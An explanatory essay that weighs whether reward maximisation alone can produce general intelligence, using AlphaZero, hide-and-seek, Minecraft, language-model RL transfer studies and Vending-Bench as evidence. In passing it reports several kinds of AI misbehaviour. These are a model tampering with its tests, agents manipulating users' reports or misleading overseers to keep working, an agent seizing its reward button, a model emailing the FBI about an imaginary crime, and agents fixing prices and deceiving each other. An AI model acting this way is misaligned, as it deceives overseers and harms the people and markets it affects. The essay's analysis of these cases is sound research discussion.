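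Turner points out that each press of the button changes the robot's neural network so that whatever led to the rubbish going into the bin becomes more likely to happen again. When the robot put the rubbish in the bin, its network was presumably processing information about the rubbish, the bin and its gripper. Training strengthens those computations and has no special tendency to create thoughts about the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it may have no more desire to press it than to do anything else.

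In reply to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets its reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal and robots that seek red things. Evolution selected people for genetic fitness, but most people want food, friends and children rather than as many copies of their genes as possible.

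A robot that cares about tidiness also has a reason not to start pressing the button, because it can foresee that doing so would strengthen the habit and leave the floor dirty. So the argument for goal preservation also gives an agent a reason not to pursue its own reward.

Turner acknowledges some of the argument's limits. In 2023, he added a note saying that the essay is about methods that adjust the policy directly, without a model of the world. An agent that predicts how much reward each plan will bring and chooses the best plan does aim at reward, or at least at its own prediction of reward. He also accepts that people seem to care about reward to some extent. He thinks that, unless they were very hungry, most people would rather have the pleasure of eating a pizza without the pizza than eat one without any pleasure.

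Turner also concedes that if a robot is trained both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, reward may be the main thing these tasks have in common. Training could then strengthen thoughts about reward in every task, but thoughts about mazes only in mazes. He adds that training also favours simply doing each rewarded activity, so the outcome remains uncertain. His concession about varied training matters more for the rich environments that Silver and colleagues have in mind, because the variety that would make one reward produce many abilities might also make agents more likely to want reward.

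In a comment on Turner's essay, the researcher Olli Järviniemi agrees that agents are not by definition reward-seekers, but thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He mentions a language model that tampered with the tests for its code. This behaviour could be reward-seeking or a learned habit of making tests pass, and the two are hard to tell apart unless passing the tests is no longer rewarded.

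The abilities can develop whether an agent wants the task done or wants the reward itself, so the learnability premise does not depend on which it wants. A robot that wants tidy floors and a robot that wants button presses both have to recognise rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. As long as tidying is the only way to get the button pressed, the same training can make both of them good at tidying.

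But their motives matter for the transfer premise. If the person starts pressing the button for watering plants instead, the robot that wants button presses has a reason to find out what has changed and learn to water plants. The robot that wants tidy floors will keep tidying until further training changes it. An agent that wanted its reward would therefore be easier to redirect towards many goals, at least while people controlled the button, but it would also have a strong reason to take control of the button itself.

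### What an agent can learn besides reward

Silver and colleagues respond to the worry that reward provides too little information by pointing first to value estimates. Suppose that eating a nut earns the squirrel a reward of 1 and that the discount γ is 0.9. After enough meals, the squirrel learns that uncovering a nut is worth 1, because it can eat the nut on the next step, and that smelling a buried nut is worth 0.9, because it can uncover the nut and then eat it. From then on, catching the smell in an unpromising spot gives the squirrel a useful signal worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the reward comes only when it eats.

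At the silent feeder, however, all the squirrel's value estimates stay at zero until it gets its first nut. Value estimates can assign credit to the steps that led to a reward, but only after an agent has found the reward.

A learned model of the world can help before that, because the agent can improve its predictions with every observation, whether or not any reward follows. If the feeder has glass sides, a squirrel that understands how the levers move the bolts could work out the combination before ever opening it. It couldn't do this if the sides were opaque. The natural world is usually more like the glass feeder, because smells, tracks and half-eaten nuts give clues about where food is. This is a reason to be more optimistic about learning in rich environments than in artificial puzzles.

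Watching others can help even more. A squirrel that sees another squirrel open the feeder can learn all 20 positions at once. People may well acquire most of their abilities this way. A child, for example, can learn to make bread without rediscovering yeast. But watching works only if another agent has already solved the problem, so it is least useful to an agent that is supposed to surpass everyone else.

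These answers make the learnability premise much more plausible for worlds full of clues and helpful neighbours, though Silver and colleagues don't claim the answers settle the matter. They accept that the difficulty of learning efficiently in complex environments has led other researchers to study simpler problems, but say they prefer to face it directly.

### The era of experience

According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* predicts that agents will gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience. That experience would eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems. The agents would use world models and keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years.

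More experience alone doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards. An agent that tried the silent feeder a million times a day would probably open it within a few days, but with 40 levers it would need about three thousand years on average. The rewards that Silver and Sutton suggest should help more, because measurements such as heart rate and exam results can change long before a user becomes fit or fluent. They could also mislead the agent, like the distance to the goal in the maze. A language tutor rewarded for exam results may drill its student in exam technique and never have a conversation with her.

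Byrnes replied to Silver and Sutton in 2025 that their proposal leaves unsolved the technical problem of alignment, which is how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. An agent whose reward depends on what its users report can increase the reward by helping them or by influencing their reports. Correcting the agent only after users notice the manipulation may just teach it to hide the manipulation better.

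Byrnes had described a related danger in *Reward Is Not Enough*. Suppose an AI system is trying to invent a better solar panel and also has to explain itself to the people in charge. If the same reward trains both activities, the system may learn to say whatever gets people to let it carry on with the solar panel, whether or not it is true. Byrnes would give the part that chooses the words its own signal, based only on how clearly and honestly it communicates. Separate signals are meant to keep people safe here, whereas the songbird needs them to learn well.

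### Subproblems that the agent sets itself

Sutton's OaK proposal, short for "options and knowledge", gives a more detailed account of how an agent could learn without waiting for rare rewards. He presented it in talks in 2025. An option is a skill made up of a way of acting and a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. The agent picks out features of its experience that seem important and sets itself the subproblem of producing each one without giving up too much reward. It learns an option that solves each subproblem and a model of where that option leads, then plans with whole options instead of single movements.

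Suppose a green light on the feeder comes on after every fifth correct lever, but the squirrel gets a reward only when the feeder opens. If the squirrel treats turning on the next light as a subproblem, it needs about 2^5 = 32 attempts for each group of five levers. That makes about 128 attempts for all four groups, instead of more than a million, and the squirrel then has four skills it can combine.

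Choosing the subproblems is difficult. A squirrel that cared about the lights would open the feeder, but one that cared about the shadows of the levers could practise for years without opening it. Sutton presents OaK as a vision, and parts of it still need work, including how to find good features automatically. The agent also has to keep its old skills as it learns new ones. Neural networks often fail to do this, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's interview with Sutton and Javed, Sutton says that the ideas behind their continual learning algorithm can solve it completely.

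OaK would also help an agent with one reward achieve other goals. An agent that sets itself many subproblems practises achieving many goals, including some that are never useful for its main reward. If somebody later wanted one of those outcomes, the agent would already have the skill, although they would still need a way to ask for it. But the variety of goals would then come partly from the method that generates the subproblems, which someone has to design well.

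### What Silver's company has announced

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia Capital describe the plan of Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build what Silver calls a superlearner. It would work out everything from basic movements to major intellectual advances without first training on human data. Huang and Lin have invested in the company, so their enthusiasm is not independent evidence that the plan will work.

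The company has ample resources. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. In September, the company confirmed that it had hired six people it calls cofounders, including four of Silver's former colleagues at Google DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run its reinforcement learning research. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google's cloud service.

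Investors provided this money before the company had an established commercial product, as Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026) notes. The announcements up to September 2026 cover funding, staff and computing power, but not a trained superlearner that outsiders could test. Such a system would be an unusually direct test of the learnability premise, because the plan rules out initial training on human data, so the system would have to find its first rewards without human knowledge to start from.

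## What trained systems show

Researchers have trained many agents to maximise rewards, and some acquired abilities that nobody rewarded directly. What we can learn from these agents depends on how many different rewards they were trained on, how varied their environments were and whether anyone tested them on new goals.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero was given only the rules of each game and began by playing at random against itself. Its only reward came at the end of each game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours.

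While learning to win at Go, AlphaZero acquired many skills that had no reward of their own. Silver and colleagues mention finding new opening sequences, understanding how local battles affect each other across the board, and playing safe when ahead. The same algorithm learned different skills in chess, such as keeping the king safe and the pieces mobile. This is good evidence that one reward can produce many abilities and make them work together.

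But all these abilities serve to win one game. The algorithm is general in that it can learn any of the three games, but each trained network plays only one. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, a network trained for chess or shogi can't play Go well. Such a network is like the agent in the 20-room building that follows signposts to room 7.

The comparison between games is a little unfair, since a chess network cannot take in a Go board. A fairer test would keep the board and change the goal, for example by asking AlphaZero's chess program to move its king to the far side whether or not it wins. The program could still look ahead, because its programmers gave it the rules, which amount to a perfect world model. But its network estimates the chance of winning, which would presumably be little help. AlphaZero's search and rules, which were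 built in rather than learned from reward, would therefore transfer better than its network.

Silver and colleagues accept that such environments are far narrower than the natural world. They expect richer environments to produce more abilities. Later experiments partly tested this prediction.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) tested an equally simple reward in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. They put small teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated physical space with movable boxes, ramps and randomly placed walls. At each step, the hiders got +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite. Agents that strayed too far from the play area got −10. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

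The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, but no reward depended on touching an object. At first they ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort, which was possible because the simulator let an agent propel itself while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything.

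These results support the richness premise better than AlphaZero does, because tool use and division of labour appeared without any reward for them. Much of the pressure came from competition, since each new strategy gave the other team a new problem. Agents also developed fewer of the six strategies when the games varied less. But Baker and colleagues thought agents in this world probably wouldn't get beyond those six.

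The researchers also tested whether the agents' skills transferred to five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with untrained agents and with agents trained only to seek out unfamiliar situations, a simple form of curiosity. In four tasks, the agents learned from a new reward. In the fifth, a counting task, the network stayed fixed except for a new output that learned to read the answer from the network's memory.

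| Task | What the agent had to do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes had gone behind each wall | Slightly worse than curiosity training |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than either alternative |
| Sequential lock | Work out the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than either alternative |
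| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than either alternative |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no training, but slightly slower learning |

The most surprising result is that hide-and-seek training didn't help the hiders learn to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though fort building was one of their main skills. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents could reuse what they had learned about perceiving the world, but that their skills were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to adapt easily. The experimenters also reset the last layer of each network before the new training, which could have erased part of a skill. Even so, the result is direct evidence against assuming that competence at a subgoal will carry over when the subgoal becomes the goal.

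### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players explore an endless, randomly generated world, gather materials and make tools. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. The agent learns a world model from its own experience and improves its policy by using the model to predict the outcomes of different actions. All the agents they trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play.

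The agent received rewards along a sequence of 12 items leading up to the diamond, although the result is often described as learning from a rare reward. These intermediate rewards probably mattered a great deal because the agent discounts future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997 and 20 steps per second, it in effect plans about 333 steps, or 17 seconds, ahead. A reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and experienced players take about 20 minutes to reach a diamond. At the start of a game, a reward for the diamond alone would therefore count for almost nothing.

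The experimenters also used a setting from earlier work that made blocks easier to break. In the ordinary game, a player has to hold down a key for a long time to break a block, which is hard for an agent that chooses each action partly at random.

In a separate experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what it observed, and less on learning to predict reward. They tested this by preventing one signal or the other from shaping the agent's internal representation of the world. The reward-is-enough hypothesis allows for extra signals such as reconstruction, but the result means that much of what DreamerV3 knew came from learning to reconstruct its observations. Its model may therefore be more useful for new goals than a value-equivalent model.

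DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. As with AlphaZero, this shows that the learning algorithm is general, not that an agent trained on one task can do the others. Hafner and colleagues suggested a single world model shared across domains as future research.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that the next version, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from a fixed dataset, without practising in the game. During the evaluation, the agent followed a sequence of prompts that specified which task to work on next. Taking goals as input made it more flexible, but it is no longer an example of one reward producing everything.

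### Many games instead of one

From the start, DeepMind's XLand project trained its agents in a simulated space that generates many different 3D worlds and multiplayer games. The agents trained by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations, and each generation learned partly from the best agent of the previous one. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) reports that they showed broad ability on tasks held back from training and seldom failed completely.

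AdA, a later agent, could also adapt quickly. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Both improved over repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans', especially early on. This is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, since the agent had to acquire a skill from little experience.

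AlphaZero, XLand's agents and AdA each maximised a single reward, but in XLand what earned that reward changed from game to game. An agent that could do only one thing would have scored badly, so breadth was part of the objective. This suggests that the spread of tasks mattered more than the use of reward.

Describing all the games as one environment with one score wouldn't change this, because XLand's designers supplied the variety that the pebble collector was supposed to find for itself.

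### Predicting text instead of maximising reward

Large language models became general in a different way. In pretraining, which comes before any reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of human writing. This gives the model some ability to translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions about chemistry, without a reward for any of these abilities.

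This is strong evidence that reward is not necessary for broad competence, though it could still be sufficient. But pretraining also closely resembles the proposal by Silver and colleagues, with prediction in place of reward. They describe pretraining as optimising "a singular objective" and credit it with progress on problems that researchers had often treated separately, such as grammar, sentiment and dialogue. The objective is simple, but the data make it demanding. Predicting the next line of a cookery book requires some knowledge of cooking, and predicting the next move in a printed chess game requires some knowledge of chess.

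However, the variety in the data comes from people. Text records what millions of writers did in pursuit of many different goals, so pretraining is more like XLand than like collecting pebbles. Text also contains many requests followed by responses. By learning to predict the responses, a model acquires something like the goal input that the signpost follower lacks.

In pretraining, a language model's guesses don't affect which text comes next, so it isn't learning from the consequences of its actions. Silver and colleagues think such learning is necessary for language in its full richness. For example, a salesperson learns which words lead to sales, and a community facing a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains. We could still count pretraining as reward maximisation by calling each correct prediction a reward of +1, but then the hypothesis would cover one of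 the methods that Silver and colleagues argue against.

### From simple games to mathematics

Developers often follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which allows a more direct test of transfer. They can reward a model for one kind of task and see whether it improves at others.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play against themselves at noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple negotiation game. The only reward was the result of each game. They tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, with some in science and other subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

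| Starting model | Average score before | After imitating winning games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains of 8 to 10.5 points for the three base models are impressive for such simple games. Training on poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, so most of its improvement didn't depend on having several games. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models carried over habits of reasoning, such as working through a problem case by case. Using another language model as a judge, they found this habit in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematical solutions late in training. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of game records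 but only 28% of mathematical solutions.

These benefits depended on the opponent and the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against a fixed opponent, the model's win rate rose from 0 to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than under self-play. The learning algorithm also had to compare each result with the usual result for that player in that game. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their mathematics scores fell from 35% to 12%. A learner can therefore lose a general ability while training on a reward meant to encourage it.

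Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, did something similar with a model that can interpret images. They trained it on Snake, steering a snake towards apples on a grid, and on a puzzle about how far an object has rotated. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. After training on both games, its score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 on mathematics and from 45.7 to 47.7 on college-level questions in various subjects. The gains were much larger on geometry, from 44.8 to 57.1, and on arithmetic about pictures of 3D blocks, from 54.9 to 81.7.

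Their experiments with Snake alone help to explain these gains.

| Training on Snake | Mathematics | Geometry | 3D blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Rewards based on random answers | 47.5 | 47.5 | 55.4 |
| Imitation of correct answers | 38.0 | 32.1 | 71.5 |
| Correct rewards, no hints | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Correct rewards, with hints | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |

Random rewards produced little improvement, so the gain depended on rewarding good answers. Xie and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to write instructions for the training prompts, such as how to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without these instructions, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points, so much of the small gain in mathematics may have come from practising a mathematical way of thinking that the prompts supplied.

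The model's gains on other games were uneven too. Its total score on seven Atari games it hadn't practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman accounted for 700 points of the increase, while the score on Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

### From mathematics to other tasks

Mathematics is popular for this kind of training because a computer can easily check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models that had received extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. Models trained by reinforcement learning transferred more than models trained to imitate worked solutions, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

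To isolate the effect of the training method, Huan and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy received a reward for correct answers, while the other learned to imitate solutions that a larger model had written. They tested both copies on mathematics, on other reasoning such as science questions and programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

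| Average score | Before training | After imitating solutions | After rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Non-reasoning tasks | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The averages for other reasoning are the means of the four individual test scores. The paper prints 60.0 for the rewarded model, which doesn't match its own figures.)

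A reward for mathematics improved performance on tasks that had no reward, which looks like the transfer that the argument needs. But about two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The copy that imitated solutions improved just as much on that test. The original model may have scored so low because it often failed to give its answer in a usable form. On a test of medical knowledge, the gain from reward was only 2.6 points.

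Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model less than imitation did, both in its internal representations and in the words it was likely to produce. The rewarded copy may have done better elsewhere partly because it forgot less. That would be an advantage of the training method, but not a new general ability.

### What the model already knew

All these experiments started from pretrained models, which makes them hard to interpret. A network that started from random weights could learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly and still score nothing on a mathematics exam, because it can't learn from the game what a prime number is or how to read a question in English. Training on games must therefore be improving how the pretrained model uses knowledge it already has.

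The model may have learned a better method of reasoning that applies to many problems, or something simpler, such as to think before answering and to state its answer clearly. The results from Liu and colleagues give some reason to suspect the simpler explanation. Self-play training raised their model's average win rate against a fixed opponent from 19% to 72% on three games it hadn't practised. An instruction-tuned model, which had learned to follow requests but had no self-play training, won 66%.

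Self-play added only 2.0 points for Llama and 1.4 for DeepSeek-Distill, which also fits this explanation, because both had already received further training after pretraining. Llama started at 23.9, so it had plenty of room to improve.

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (2025) reports a different kind of transfer. After training on Minesweeper, an agent built on a language model improved with practice at Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. An agent trained on Frozen Lake also improved with practice at Minesweeper. The agent's weights stayed fixed during the new game, so the improvement came from reasoning about its experience. This flexibility is impressive, but again we can't tell how much of it came from the first game and how much from pretraining.

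These studies therefore support the claim that a narrow reward can improve a system that is already fairly general, but they provide much less evidence about whether such a reward could have made it general.

### Running a vending machine

In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model has to make money from a simulated vending machine, a single goal that requires many subgoals. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year. The model has to order stock, set prices, pay daily fees, deal with disruptions and negotiate with suppliers, some of whom are hostile.

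When the original test appeared, models were better at the individual subtasks than at the whole task. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes each subtask as very simple but reports that performance often deteriorated over a long run. *Autonomous Organizations*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Andon Labs' founders, describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to falling profits by emailing the FBI about an imaginary cybercrime. An agent that can achieve every subgoal separately may therefore still fail at the goal they serve, because it also has to choose between them and remember what it has already done.

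Later models did much better. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 over five runs, while Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. In a competitive version of the test, the agents run machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in August, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The August and February results aren't comparable, because competitors affect each other's sales.

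The competing agents could email each other and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Price-fixing and deception can arise as subgoals of making money, even in a fairly simple simulated business. This gives some support to the richness premise, although the agents already had language and knowledge of business before the simulation began.

Vending-Bench instructs an already trained model to make a profit and scores it on its final balance. The model has its general abilities before it receives this goal, so the benchmark doesn't show that a reward for profit produces them. To test the argument by Silver and colleagues, researchers would have to train an agent on profit alone and then give it a different task.

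The final balance is also a crude measure of ability. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a related test, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. One agent might do well by negotiating skilfully, and another by selling the same popular drink every day.

Andon Labs has also tested AI agents on physical vending machines, and by August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI and related companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs to restock the machines. Customers can also make custom orders, so pursuing profit involves serving other people's goals. This resembles the case of the worker whose employers keep setting new tasks.

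### A cleaner test

A better test of the argument would be to train an agent on one reward, with no human data, and then evaluate it on goals it had never been rewarded for. The hide-and-seek experiments come closest, but their world had only a few kinds of object.

Suppose we put an agent on a simulated island with weather, seasons, plants, tools and other animals, and reward it only for keeping its energy level up. It starts with random weights and gets no recordings of people, no written instructions and no bonus for milestones such as making a first tool. It may invent its own subgoals or seek out novelty, as long as its designers don't choose the signals for these with the evaluation in mind. These conditions rule out rewards based on users' requests, as in Silver and Sutton's "era of experience", because the requests would already cover many goals.

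A separate team would write the evaluation goals and keep them secret until training ended. Some should be former subgoals, such as building a shelter when the agent doesn't need one. Others should be useless for getting energy, such as arranging stones in order of size. The experimenters could check the training records to see whether the agent had ever achieved these by accident.

Researchers would also need a way to tell the agent what to do, but training it to follow requests would give it practice at many goals. The simplest solution is to change the reward and measure how much experience the agent needs to succeed. This tests how quickly the agent learns a new goal, not whether it can pursue one immediately, so a good result would support only a weaker version of the transfer premise.

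The comparisons matter as much as the agent itself. An untrained agent would show how hard each goal is to learn from scratch. An agent trained only on curiosity would show whether any long stay on the island is enough. An agent trained on many rewards for the same number of steps would show how much generality is lost by training on only one. The experimenters could also train agents on a different single reward to test the robustness premise, or on the same reward in a much simpler world to test whether the world's richness matters.

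Former subgoals and other evaluation goals need separate scores, because a combined average could hide the most important result. Suppose 20 of 100 evaluation goals are former subgoals, and an untrained agent needs 10 million steps to learn each of the 100. If the island agent needs 1 million steps for each former subgoal and still needs 10 million for each of the others, its average is 8.2 million. That average would suggest modest general transfer even though the agent had gained nothing on 80 of the goals.

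Such a test would require a lot of simulated experience. With the standard settings, the hide-and-seek agents needed 31.7 billion frames to reach the fourth of their six strategies. If the agent on the island never learned to keep its energy up, that would count against the learnability premise but leave transfer untested. A failure would be most informative if the agent kept its energy up through every season but then took as long as an untrained agent to learn to put stones in order.
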